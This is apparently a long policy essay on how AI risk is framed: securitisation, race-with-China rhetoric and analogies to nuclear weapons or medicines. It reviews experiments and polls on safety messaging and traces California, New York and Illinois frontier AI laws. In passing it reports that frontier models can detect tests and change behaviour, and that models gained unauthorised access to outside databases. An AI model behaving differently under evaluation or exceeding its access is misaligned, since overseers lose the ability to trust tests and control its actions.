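| Who declares the threat | What they say is in danger | Main audience | Exceptional measure | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI scientists and executives | Humanity, from AI that nobody can control | Governments and the public | A pause, a ban or an international monopoly | A voluntary accord, but no ban |
| Security officials, advisers and some technology companies | The United States, from Chinese AI | Congress and the president | Export controls and a state-led AGI programme | Chip controls from October 2022, which Trump later loosened, but no AGI programme |
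| Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary | Military operations, from Anthropic's limits on its models | The courts | A supply-chain blacklist | Courts upheld one designation and struck down the other |

People who fear for humanity and people who fear for the United States both talk about survival, but the first group wants the United States and China to stop the AI race together, while the second wants the United States to win it. A warning that AI could be overwhelmingly powerful can therefore increase support for racing, even if its author wants a halt, when the audience worries more about China than about losing control of AI.

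Securitisation can quickly bring money and attention to a neglected danger. But it also moves decisions to people who work in secret, which makes it harder for outsiders to check whether the threat is real or the measure works. For this reason, Buzan and his colleagues generally preferred to deal with problems through ordinary politics.

### What each comparison makes seem natural

The arrangements in the dispute over centralisation each have a matching comparison:

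| AI is like | Who seems fit to control it | Rules that seem natural | Where the comparison breaks down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Governments and their armed forces | State monopoly, secrecy, treaties | Companies already sell AI to the public, and copying a finished model costs very little |
| Aircraft or medicines | A specialised regulator | Licences, tests before release, recalls | A model may behave differently during a test, and nobody can recall published weights |
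| Particle physics | Scientists from several countries | Shared laboratories and budgets | Particle physics has few military or commercial uses |
| Ordinary software | Developers and their customers | Open competition, with repairs after release | Some kinds of damage might be impossible to repair |

Drug trials are useful because a drug works the same way in a trial as it does afterwards. Rendall and colleagues point out that frontier models can often detect when they are being tested and sometimes change their behaviour. A regulator that copied the approval process for medicines could therefore follow every step correctly and still approve a dangerous model.

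*Strategic Competition in an Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a report from the Washington defence think tank CNAS, likened AI to electricity or the combustion engine rather than to any weapon. China's main economic planning body has also compared AI with electricity. This comparison makes a monopoly on AI seem strange, because a country benefits from electricity by using it everywhere. It doesn't help with understanding loss of control, because a power station has no goals of its own.

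In June 2026 David Sacks argued that comparing AI with nuclear weapons invites nationalisation. He has a point, since Aschenbrenner and Ackerman both use the comparison to argue for state control, even though the Manhattan Project has weaknesses as a model. An executive who uses the comparison to ask for light regulation may instead persuade the audience that the state should take control.

But the nuclear comparison does not necessarily lead to nationalisation. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the US government a monopoly on nuclear technology, but Congress changed the law in 1954 so that private companies could own reactors under licence. People have also used the comparison to argue for international inspections and for threats to sabotage a rival's project. It makes state involvement seem natural, but the form of involvement depends on whether people are thinking of bombs or power stations.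 Sacks's remark also gives no reason to think the comparison is wrong. If AI could kill millions of people, describing it as ordinary software would hide the danger.

### The warning about race rhetoric

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) warned that talk of a race to develop AI could be dangerous, as could an actual race. Such talk could encourage people to cut corners on safety and governance, and it could make conflict more likely. The two Cambridge researchers accepted that the talk had some basis, since companies were competing for scarce talent and China had announced ambitious goals. But they wanted researchers to look for other ways to describe AI development that would encourage cooperation.

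Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, explain how talk of an AI race could start one, even if neither country wanted one at first. If American officials say they are in a race and increase spending, Chinese officials may see this as a sign of hostile intent and increase theirs. The Americans can then point to Chinese spending as proof that they were right.

Arbel and Tokson, both law professors, worry most about the effect on safety. Governments normally weigh the benefits of a leading industry against the harm it might do, as they do for medicines, cars and power stations. But in a race, any rule that slows development can seem to help the opponent. Hegseth has openly made this argument, saying that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

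Companies have used competition with China to argue against regulation and for government support. Transformer traces the argument back to at least 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg told the US Senate that restricting uses such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. In 2024, a website funded by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that California's SB 1047 would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI's advice to the Trump administration on its AI plan mentioned China more than 30 times, including in arguments for more data centres and looser copyright rules. The AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* describes the arms race story as a critical asset for American companies because it wins them government support.

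The claim may still be true, but safety warnings are clearly not the only warnings that benefit AI companies. A company can frighten officials with its own technology or with China's, and warnings about China usually lead to more money and fewer rules.

### Is there really a race with China?

The first evidence that the race is real is how close the competitors are. In December 2026 the best Chinese open-weight model was only about three months behind the American frontier. In *How China Caught Up on AI*, Campbell (2026) thought China might win through scale, speed and practical use. The Chinese government said in 2017 that it wanted to be a world leader in AI by 2030, and the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. Some companies are now discussing AI that trains itself, the most dangerous step. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026),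 Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training".

*Counter considerations on AI arms races* notes that supporters of racing usually claim China would race whatever the United States did. If they are right, the United States could not prevent a race through diplomacy or slow China down by avoiding the word "race", and gentler language might only leave the United States unprepared.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who co-wrote the 2018 warning, has since examined whether China fits this description. Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025) also contrasts China's long-term development goals with Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence.

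Transformer's article, based on a study that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote, gives several pieces of evidence:

- China's AI+ Initiative, its most detailed national plan for AI, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. It is mainly about using AI across the economy.
- The five-year plan that China published in March 2026 mentions general AI, but only says the country will "explore development paths" towards it.
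- The government has not pooled the country's compute, which a serious state project to build AGI would need.
- Zhipu had raised about $2 billion in total, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI.

Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* takes a position between the two. Its author, Kyle Chan, told Transformer that Chinese developers are racing to make AI efficient, get people to use it and build it into physical machines. This would make China a serious economic competitor, but not one pursuing the same goal.

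Arbel and Tokson also object that AI has no finish line. The leader's discoveries also help those behind. OpenAI kept its methods secret when it released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, but competitors learned from the release that the approach worked. DeepSeek had its own reasoning model four months later. Arbel and Tokson admit that some technological leads last for decades, as with stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines. They also accept that self-improving AI could produce a lasting lead if its progress were exponential, which they doubt.

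That exception matters because the people who most fear a race usually expect rapid self-improvement. If they are right, the race could have something close to a finish line, and the example of o1 would be a poor guide, because a competitor that needs four months to catch up might not have that long.

The evidence supports some uses of the word "race" much better than others. AI companies are clearly racing each other, and the US and Chinese governments both want their countries to lead. There is much less evidence that China's government is racing to build superintelligence to dominate the world. Rendall and colleagues doubt that even the US government has been consistent about racing, because it has allowed Nvidia to sell powerful chips to China. Yet officials who want to treat any slowdown as surrender rely on the claim that China is racing for world dominance, which has the least support.

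China's plans could change. Its government's current intentions may also matter less than they seem, because a private Chinese company could reach AGI first and the state could then take it over. Chinese officials are also paying more attention to extreme possibilities. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that an intelligence explosion could produce AI that threatens human survival. The article did not call for a slowdown, and some readers may see it as only the journal's own view. Still, it shows that we can infer less and less about what Chinese leaders think from the absence of superintelligence in earlier plans.

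### Changes of wording since 2023

The scientists and executives who signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk said that AI's dangers deserve priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They did not call AI a weapon or recommend a state monopoly. The comparison with pandemics could just as easily suggest monitoring and shared research, but the nuclear comparison has been much more prominent in later debate, perhaps because it offers a clearer picture of who should be in control.

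Britain and the United States both set up AI safety institutes in November 2023, and both dropped the word "safety" from their institutes' names in 2025. In February Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would concentrate on serious dangers such as weapons and cyberattacks, and would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. In June the Trump administration renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

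The British institute's new name emphasises national security, while the American centre's emphasises business. Their work has changed less than the new names imply. The American centre still evaluates some leading companies' models, as ABC News reported in September 2026, and the two bodies tested Kimi K3's hacking skills together in July 2026. The British institute changed policy by dropping bias from its work, not by changing one word of its name, although the new name may affect who applies for jobs there and which ministers defend its budget.

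Trump's language changed much more sharply. On 14 September 2026, two days after Amodei called for pacing, he wrote that AI "taking over the World, destroying Humanity" was a "HOAX". He also described a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres and said that only China was happy about it, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). He was claiming that China benefits from the warnings, and did not offer evidence that it was behind them.

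In *I am the Hoax Buster*, Basu (2026) reports that Trump grouped fear of AI with climate change, his impeachments and the investigation into his links with Russia. That gives his supporters a reason to reject the warnings out of loyalty, without considering whether they are true. In terms of securitisation theory, Trump denied the threat from AI and presented safety campaigners as a threat to American leadership. On who should control AI, he wrote that the only guardrail it needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT".

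His government's actions did not closely match his language. It had already ordered Anthropic to suspend two models in June, and it continued to test others. Fifteen days after the posts, the leading developers signed their voluntary accord at the White House. On 20 November, the day after meeting Xi Jinping, Trump said they had agreed to "joint guardrails" for AI, though China's published record of the meeting gave little detail. Trump had used the word "hoax" less than ten weeks earlier. There was no binding federal law on frontier AI at either point.

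### Did the words change the policies?

The idea of an AI race has accompanied opposite policies on chip exports. Under President Biden, officials who feared that China might reach AGI first restricted its access to advanced chips. Trump kept the idea of a race, but Sacks defined victory as a world that runs on American technology, which made selling chips abroad seem like progress. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) points out that the administration published a plan with the tagline "Winning the Race" at about the time it resumed sales of certain Nvidia chips to China.

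The word "race" therefore cannot explain which policy a government chooses. Beliefs about how soon AGI will arrive probably explain more, as do the companies and advisers closest to each president. The race story may still have made it harder, under both presidents, to consider slowing down together with China. This effect is difficult to detect, because a proposal that nobody dares to make never reaches a vote or becomes law.

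*The Stories We Govern By* (2025) compares texts by people who fear extinction from AI, people who want to speed up its development and scholars who focus on present harms. This can show how differently the three groups picture the future and people's ability to shape it. But studies of language alone cannot show that a story changed a decision, because researchers would also need to know what officials would have done without it.

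The timing of a policy change can help show whether talk of an arms race influenced it, but other events at the time may also explain the change. The Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, while defence companies were warning about China. In the same years Russia invaded Ukraine and OpenAI released ChatGPT, and either event might have increased the request without any talk of a race.

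Records of how officials reached a decision are better evidence. In 2021 a national commission on AI warned about China and recommended tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. Jason Matheny, who had worked on the commission, later advised the White House, which introduced broad controls in October 2022. The commission's warning plausibly influenced that policy, though Matheny and his colleagues might have wanted the controls anyway. Records can also weaken such an explanation. Opponents of California's SB 1047 warned that it would help China, and the governor vetoed it, but the main reason he gave was that the bill singled out the largest models whether or not people used them in risky settings.

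Comparing many decisions can also mislead. Samm Sacks of New America, a think tank, told Transformer that it is an open secret in Washington that attaching the word "China" to anything gets it done. Suppose Congress passed 60 per cent of bills that mentioned China and 30 per cent of the rest. The word would seem to double a bill's chances, but the same figures could arise if it had no effect. For example, Congress might pass 70 per cent of defence bills and 20 per cent of other bills, whether or not they mentioned China. If 80 per cent of the bills that mentioned China were defence bills, compared with 20 per cent of the rest, the pass rates would still be 60 and 30 per cent.

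Researchers can avoid this problem by showing different wording to randomly chosen groups of people. Such experiments can measure an effect on voters, but not on a president who makes one decision after reading one briefing, because there is no control group for comparison. For decisions at that level, the best evidence may come from people who were present. Samm Sacks was at a conference in Shanghai when the Trump administration published its plan, which opens by declaring a race for "global dominance". A Chinese participant at the conference said the plan had made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety rules.

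## What do experiments and surveys show about safety messages?

Critics often complain that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI is already doing. Sarah Shoker, the former OpenAI team leader, made this complaint in a September 2026 Associated Press story on ABC News. She said people were once again talking about existential risk, the danger of extinction or a similarly permanent disaster, while "deprioritizing a number of other safety-critical risks that exist today".

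Warnings about extinction from AI might make individuals worry less about surveillance or biased software. They might also lead institutions such as the press, legislatures and funders to spend less time and money on those problems. Randomised experiments can test only the effect on individuals.

### Does reading about extinction reduce concern about present harms?

For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Hoes and Gilardi ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants, 1,500 in Britain and the rest in the United States. One group read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity's survival. Other groups read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read no headlines. To keep the style consistent across groups, Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite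 real headlines in the style of the New York Times.

Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely the harms were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The table shows how the extinction headlines changed average ratings compared with the control group.

| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Significant after adjustment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
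| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | Yes |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | Yes |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | No |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | No |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | No |
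| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | Just missed |
| Impact of immediate harm | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | No |

The adjustment is necessary because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 predictions in advance. At the usual 5 per cent threshold, three or four of these would look significant by chance even if the headlines had no effect.

The extinction headlines made people somewhat more likely to believe that AI could cause a catastrophe, and in the first experiment they also slightly increased concern about immediate harms. In the second experiment, readers of the extinction headlines thought immediate harms would matter less. This is the best evidence for distraction, but the result narrowly missed significance and did not recur in the larger third experiment. Hoes was more cautious in a University of Zurich news release than in the paper's title, saying only that discussing long-term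 risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of attention to present problems.

The participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and read the headlines only once. The experiments also left out the competition for news space that worries many critics. A newspaper that puts extinction on its front page has less room there for other stories, but participants who read about extinction did not miss a headline about bias as a result.

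### News coverage and legislative time

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI as human, draws a similar distinction. It accepts that Hoes and Gilardi's result is evidence against distraction in individuals, but says the effect on institutions' agendas, funding and regulatory attention is still open. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

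Researchers could test how a prominent warning affects institutions by counting news articles, parliamentary hearings and grants on each kind of risk before and after it. The effect of the 2023 extinction-risk statement would be hard to isolate, because ChatGPT had appeared six months earlier and was drawing attention to every kind of AI risk.

Internet searches are a cruder measure of attention. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) found that very few people searched for "AI extinction", even after the well-known open letters of 2023. Searches for "AI regulation" were also close to zero until August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots. Extinction warnings therefore can't have displaced much public interest in regulation. But searches don't measure how legislators spend their time.

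Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, found that AI was not prominent in parties' programmes or social media posts in Europe or the United States. This suggests that all AI risks together received little political attention, but it does not show how parties divided that attention between extinction and other harms. AI has since become a much bigger election issue in the United States.

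### Jobs, children and extinction

Trippenbach and colleagues also tested which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition. In October 2025 they showed 1,063 Americans sets of four messages, drawn from 18 on six themes, and asked them to pick the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and messages about existential risk did worst. Messages about weapons of mass destruction came in between and appealed most to Trump voters and the oldest participants.

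This method ranks messages against each other but does not measure whether any of them changes people's minds, so a message's rank does not show whether it increases support for regulation. The result also suits Trippenbach and colleagues, who want a public campaign based on everyday concerns.

They suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and find it hard to relate to a danger they have never experienced. Nuclear war, the obvious counterexample, did mobilise the public, but they reply that many campaigners remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. The message test does not show whether any of these explanations is right.

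A British trial also found extinction the least effective subject, according to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the online forum LessWrong. In March 2026 the research group Social Change Lab had 3,467 adults read about different AI harms and measured their willingness to act. On an index where environmental harm scored 100, job losses scored 58, damage to relationships 38 and extinction 14. Jobs did best in the American test but not in the British one, so campaigners should be careful about applying one country's ranking in another.

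In late 2024, Battiston and colleagues surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy to measure support for government action. They showed some respondents a statement by a fictional politician about automation and AI. In the control group, 64 per cent wanted politicians to intervene. A pessimistic statement about jobs raised this share by 6.7 percentage points, one that balanced good and bad effects raised it by 4 points, and an optimistic one lowered it by 2.6 points.

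The balanced statement also made people about 3 points less willing to sign a petition, as did the optimistic one. A message can therefore increase support for government action while making people less willing to campaign for it. Stated willingness was a poor guide to behaviour. Almost 43 per cent of participants said they would sign a petition, but only about 3 per cent did.

Messages about AI's environmental benefits can reduce support for regulation too. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) found this in an experiment with 2,142 Americans, reported in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*. People who read these messages were also more willing to subsidise AI adoption.

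### Warnings from executives and a real incident

In July and August 2026 the research firm Engagious held focus groups with liberal and conservative men and women, who used dials to show their reactions as they listened to a message. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that the first script cited warnings by Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

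For the second round, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with an account of the Hugging Face incident. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious found that the account had a "sizable persuasive effect" and made future dangers seem plausible to people who might otherwise have dismissed them as science fiction.

These were small discussions without a control group, and Engagious changed other parts of the script between rounds, so the incident may not explain the whole difference. Still, the result makes sense if people suspect executives' motives.

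In the first round, participants also supported all six proposed policies, including government testing, mandatory incident reports and a way to turn AI off in a crisis, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Someone who wants those rules may not need to convince voters that extinction is likely. A ban on superintelligence or an international monopoly would be harder to justify without that belief, because everyday harms give little reason for either.

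Criticism of corporate power may appeal to people with very different politics. *UK Compass*, a British survey, found that of the frames it tested, only reining in the power of technology billionaires united supporters of the left-wing Greens and the right-wing Reform UK. But people who distrust billionaires could want to regulate their companies, break them up or nationalise them, so this agreement could easily end once a government chose a remedy.

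### Do voters want to beat China?

The way pollsters ask about China makes a large difference. In June 2026 only 43 per cent of Americans, including 54 per cent of Republicans and 34 per cent of Democrats, said it was extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI (Pew Research Center, 2026). But RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* reports majority support when people rated leadership from 0 (unimportant) to 10 (critical to the national interest). The surveys also used different samples, so wording may explain only part of the gap.

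Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* found in April 2026 that most American voters preferred stricter AI rules even if China might take the lead. Republicans were more opposed to regulation than Democrats and independents were.

A March survey also found more support for guardrails than for the view that leading China matters (Jones, 2026, *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*). However, the group that commissioned it, the Human Artistry Campaign, represents artists and writers who feel threatened by AI.

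Together, these polls suggest that many voters would like the United States to lead but would accept some risk to that lead in return for safety rules. They do not show that voters would feel the same if China moved ahead. Some of the conservative men in Engagious' groups worried that American rules would not restrain China, and most of these men wanted a binding international agreement.

GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, from 2019, describes an experiment that tested messages about an arms race. Most did little to change opinions, but one produced a 27 per cent drop in agreement that the United States should invest more in military AI. People who saw that message were also more likely to think such investment was incompatible with cooperating with China. This suggests describing the downsides of a race can weaken support for it, but the experiment took place before most people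 had used a chatbot, and opinions may be harder to change now.

### How experts rank concentration of power

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The three rounds took place between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them.

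Experts rated the harm each risk might cause over five years, from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). They considered one scenario with no new safeguards and another in which governments and organisations took practical, cost-effective measures. The four highest-rated risks were almost level:

| Risk | Average severity, no new safeguards | Chance of catastrophe, no new safeguards | Chance of catastrophe, practical measures |
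|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |

When the experts chose the three risks that worried them most, 23.5 per cent included power centralisation, compared with the 12.5 per cent expected if they had chosen at random. It ranked second, after weapons and cyberattacks.

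The 18 per cent figure covers more than the chance of a dictatorship. Saeri and colleagues define power centralisation to include inequality and the unfair distribution of AI's benefits, as well as control by a small group. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or damage to democracy on a global scale, so a large enough financial loss would count even if every government survived.

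Experts estimated that practical measures would reduce the chance of catastrophe from competition by 58 per cent, but from power centralisation by only 39 per cent. This fits Forethought's preference for regulation over a merger, but the support is weak. Saeri and colleagues did not specify the measures, so each expert may have imagined different ones. Experts also rated only the risks they knew about, so the two estimates may come from different experts.

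Specialists who agree to take a survey about AI risk may be more worried than others in their field. Saeri and colleagues also note that specialists often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than people with good forecasting records do. Saeri and colleagues did not ask whether governments should centralise AI development, so someone who fears competition and someone who fears a single powerful project could both cite the results.

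Estimates of extinction risk depend heavily on who answers and whether researchers report the median or the mean. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median was 5 per cent, but the mean was 16.2 per cent because some researchers gave much higher figures. The audience at a Harvard event on the subject gave an average of 50.5 per cent beforehand. People who attend such an event are probably more worried than most, and they answered a slightly different question.

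Some disagreement among experts may come from unfamiliarity with the arguments, which was common in the survey that Hastings-Woodhouse cites. The sceptics may still be right, but an average of expert opinion combines people who have considered and rejected the arguments with people who have never encountered them.

### Who does the public want in charge?

AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June survey of 1,007 likely American voters, with a margin of error of about four percentage points. It asked people to choose between pairs of policies:

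| Choice | Option with more support | Option with less support |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety standards or no regulation | Standards, 78% | No regulation, 8% |
| A ban on more powerful AI or no regulation | Ban, 63% | No regulation, 17% |
| Mandatory safety standards or a ban on more powerful AI | Standards, 66% | Ban, 21% |
| Required or voluntary government review | Required, 65% | Voluntary, 22% |
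| Government-led or company-led safety standards | Government-led, 62% | Company-led, 24% |

The survey asked about a ban that would last until research proved more powerful systems safe. Support was 63 per cent when the alternative was no regulation, but 21 per cent when the alternative was mandatory standards. A campaigner could truthfully say that most voters prefer a ban or that most reject one, depending on which question they quoted.

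In the same survey, 82 per cent agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it. The statement resembles a temporary ban, but the question did not offer mandatory standards as an alternative. People also tend to agree with statements pollsters read to them, which can make support look higher than it is.

Questions about general concern have a similar problem. When the AI Policy Institute offered a neutral answer, 56 per cent said they were more concerned than excited, 18 per cent were more excited, and 19 per cent were neutral. The Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* gave voters four descriptions of AI with no neutral choice, and 36 per cent called AI a big threat while 35 per cent called it concerning, a total of 71 per cent.

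Wording also affects opposition to local data centres. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 57 per cent preferred a ban to data centres with no AI rules, but 38 per cent preferred a ban when the alternative included safeguards. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 49 per cent opposed local data centres and 30 per cent were neutral.

People may prefer government control to company control without trusting the government. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* cites figures showing that 89 per cent of British people want an independent AI regulator with real powers, while 84 per cent worry that the government cares more about the technology industry than about public safety. Engagious heard similar doubts in its American focus groups. Conservatives distrusted bureaucracy but accepted specific rules, and some liberals feared that companies would ignore the rules or that officials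 would enforce them badly.

These findings show support for public regulation much more clearly than for public ownership. The AI Policy Institute asked who should lead on safety standards, not who should build the models. A voter who chose government-led standards could still oppose Aschenbrenner's national project or Ackerman's plan to take over the companies.

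## How safety arguments entered laws and government agreements

Voters' support for binding safety standards has led to frontier AI laws in only three states: California, New York and Illinois. By December 2026 Congress had passed none, and the White House relied on a voluntary accord. The drafts, vetoes and amendments behind these measures are better evidence than speeches of whether a safety argument changed what companies must do or politicians only repeated it.

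### The bill California's governor vetoed

California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047) in August 2024. It covered models whose training took more than 10^26 operations, about five times GPT-4's training compute, and cost more than $100 million. Under the final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), developers would have had to:

- protect a model against theft and be able to shut it down completely, before they began to train it
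- test whether it could cause "critical harm", such as mass deaths from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure
- keep it off the market if the risk of such harm was unreasonable
- hire an independent auditor every year from 2026
- report safety incidents within 72 hours.

If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the state could have sought a penalty of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used in training, and up to 30 per cent for later violations. For a $100 million training run, the maximum penalties would have been $10 million for the first violation and $30 million for later ones. A new Board of Frontier Models would have approved the detailed regulations.

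Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, told KQED that it dealt with harms "people are trying to perpetrate today", such as shutting down the electric grid or building a chemical weapon. He feared that large AI models would make these attacks easier. Later events support his fear about hacking. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) notes that models have exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases.

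SB 1047 would not have covered models that cost less than $100 million to train. A company that adapted somebody else's model would have counted as its developer only if it spent more than $10 million on the changes. The common objection that safety laws crush start-ups therefore applies poorly to this bill.

Critics had a better case on open models. Many feared that the shutdown rule would ban these models, but the final text avoided this by limiting the rule to copies the developer controlled. Developers still had to consider what other people could do with a modified copy, including one with its safeguards removed. A company with a dangerous model might therefore have been able to sell access to it but not publish its weights.

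Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He was right about the coverage, since officials could have changed the compute threshold later but not the $100 million minimum.

He also complained that the bill applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large model. This was only partly fair, because although the duties depended on the model and not on how people used it, they were meant to prevent extreme harm, not everyday mistakes. His letter does not mention China, which opponents had said the bill would help. He sided with Wiener on the central safety argument, writing that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe".

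### What changed in SB 53

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts how California should regulate frontier AI. They reported in June 2025, and Wiener rewrote another bill, SB 53, to follow their advice. Newsom signed it that September.

The experts were trying to solve what Ziosi calls an evidence dilemma. Governments may lock in bad rules if they act too early, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious danger. SB 53 therefore lets companies choose their own safety practices, but makes them disclose enough for the state to check their claims. Large developers must publish a safety framework, report serious incidents and protect employees who raise concerns.

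SB 53 has no shutdown requirement, no ban on releasing dangerous models and no new board. In July 2025 the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) proposed adding yearly audits from 2030, but the final law does not require them. The committee also wanted to exempt companies with less than $100 million in annual revenue, and the final law set the threshold for its main duties at $500 million.

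Even this lighter bill had opponents, including two technology industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress. Critics of such laws usually argue that there is too little evidence of danger to justify them. This objection is much weaker against SB 53 than against SB 1047, because one of SB 53's main purposes is to collect such evidence.

Newsom's stated reasons do not explain the change well. SB 53 has the same compute threshold as SB 1047 and also exempts smaller companies from most of its duties, so his complaint that SB 1047 covered only the largest developers applies even more to SB 53. The bills differ most in how much the state could demand of those developers. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) attributes the new focus on transparency partly to the controversy over SB 1047, whose liability rules were among its most disputed provisions.

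Safety arguments shaped which dangers SB 53 covers. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes help with weapons of mass destruction, serious crimes that an AI commits without supervision, and a model that escapes its developer's control. An ordinary consumer protection law would be unlikely to cover the last of these. But the backlash against SB 1047 seems to have determined how much companies must do about those dangers. In February 2026, for example, a month after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic was still able to drop its promise to pause regardless of what competitors did.

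### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act went through a similar change. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred the release of models that posed certain risks, but they later overhauled it to resemble California's law. Illinois followed with SB 315 in July 2026. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), an alert from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes the three laws as a single template with some local differences.

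| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended | SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | California | California | New York | Illinois |
| Status | Vetoed in 2024 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect in January 2027 | Takes effect in January 2027; main duties in 2028 |
| Models covered | Above 10^26 operations and $100 million | Above 10^26 operations | Above 10^26 operations | Above 10^26 operations |
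| Revenue at which the main duties begin | No minimum | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million |
| Ban on releasing dangerous models | Yes | No | No | No |
| Independent audits | Every year from 2026 | No | No | Every year from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |

Some of SB 1047's provisions have therefore returned in other states. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, advocates also wanted audits in the California and New York laws but succeeded only in Illinois. The Illinois law also requires checks for conflicts of interest, which partly addresses Karpf's worry about evaluators who hope to work for the company they are evaluating.

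The penalties are still lower than those in SB 1047. New York and Illinois can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. At its August revenue rate, Anthropic took in $1 million about every eight minutes, so bad publicity from a failed audit would probably worry the company more than the fine.

The revenue threshold protects new companies but leaves a gap in coverage. SB 1047 would have fully covered an investor-funded start-up with no revenue that spent $200 million training a model with more than 10^26 operations. The three state laws would exempt the same start-up from their main duties, even if its model were the most dangerous in the country. The laws are therefore unlikely to reduce the number of developers much and, if anything, may slightly help challengers catch up.

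Some people who normally oppose regulation now support the light approach. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. Ziosi also sees SB 53 as only a first step, and wants California to prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

### Attempts to override state laws

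As states passed these laws, federal politicians tried several times to override them. One budget bill included a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove it. President Trump then issued an executive order against state rules. KPMG (2026) warned in August that some state laws might face challenges under the order.

The most ambitious attempt was the Great American AI Act, a draft of nearly 300 pages by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. It combined federal audits of frontier developers with a broad override of state AI laws. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) considered it the best federal plan for frontier safety so far, but thought the override would make it do more harm than good.

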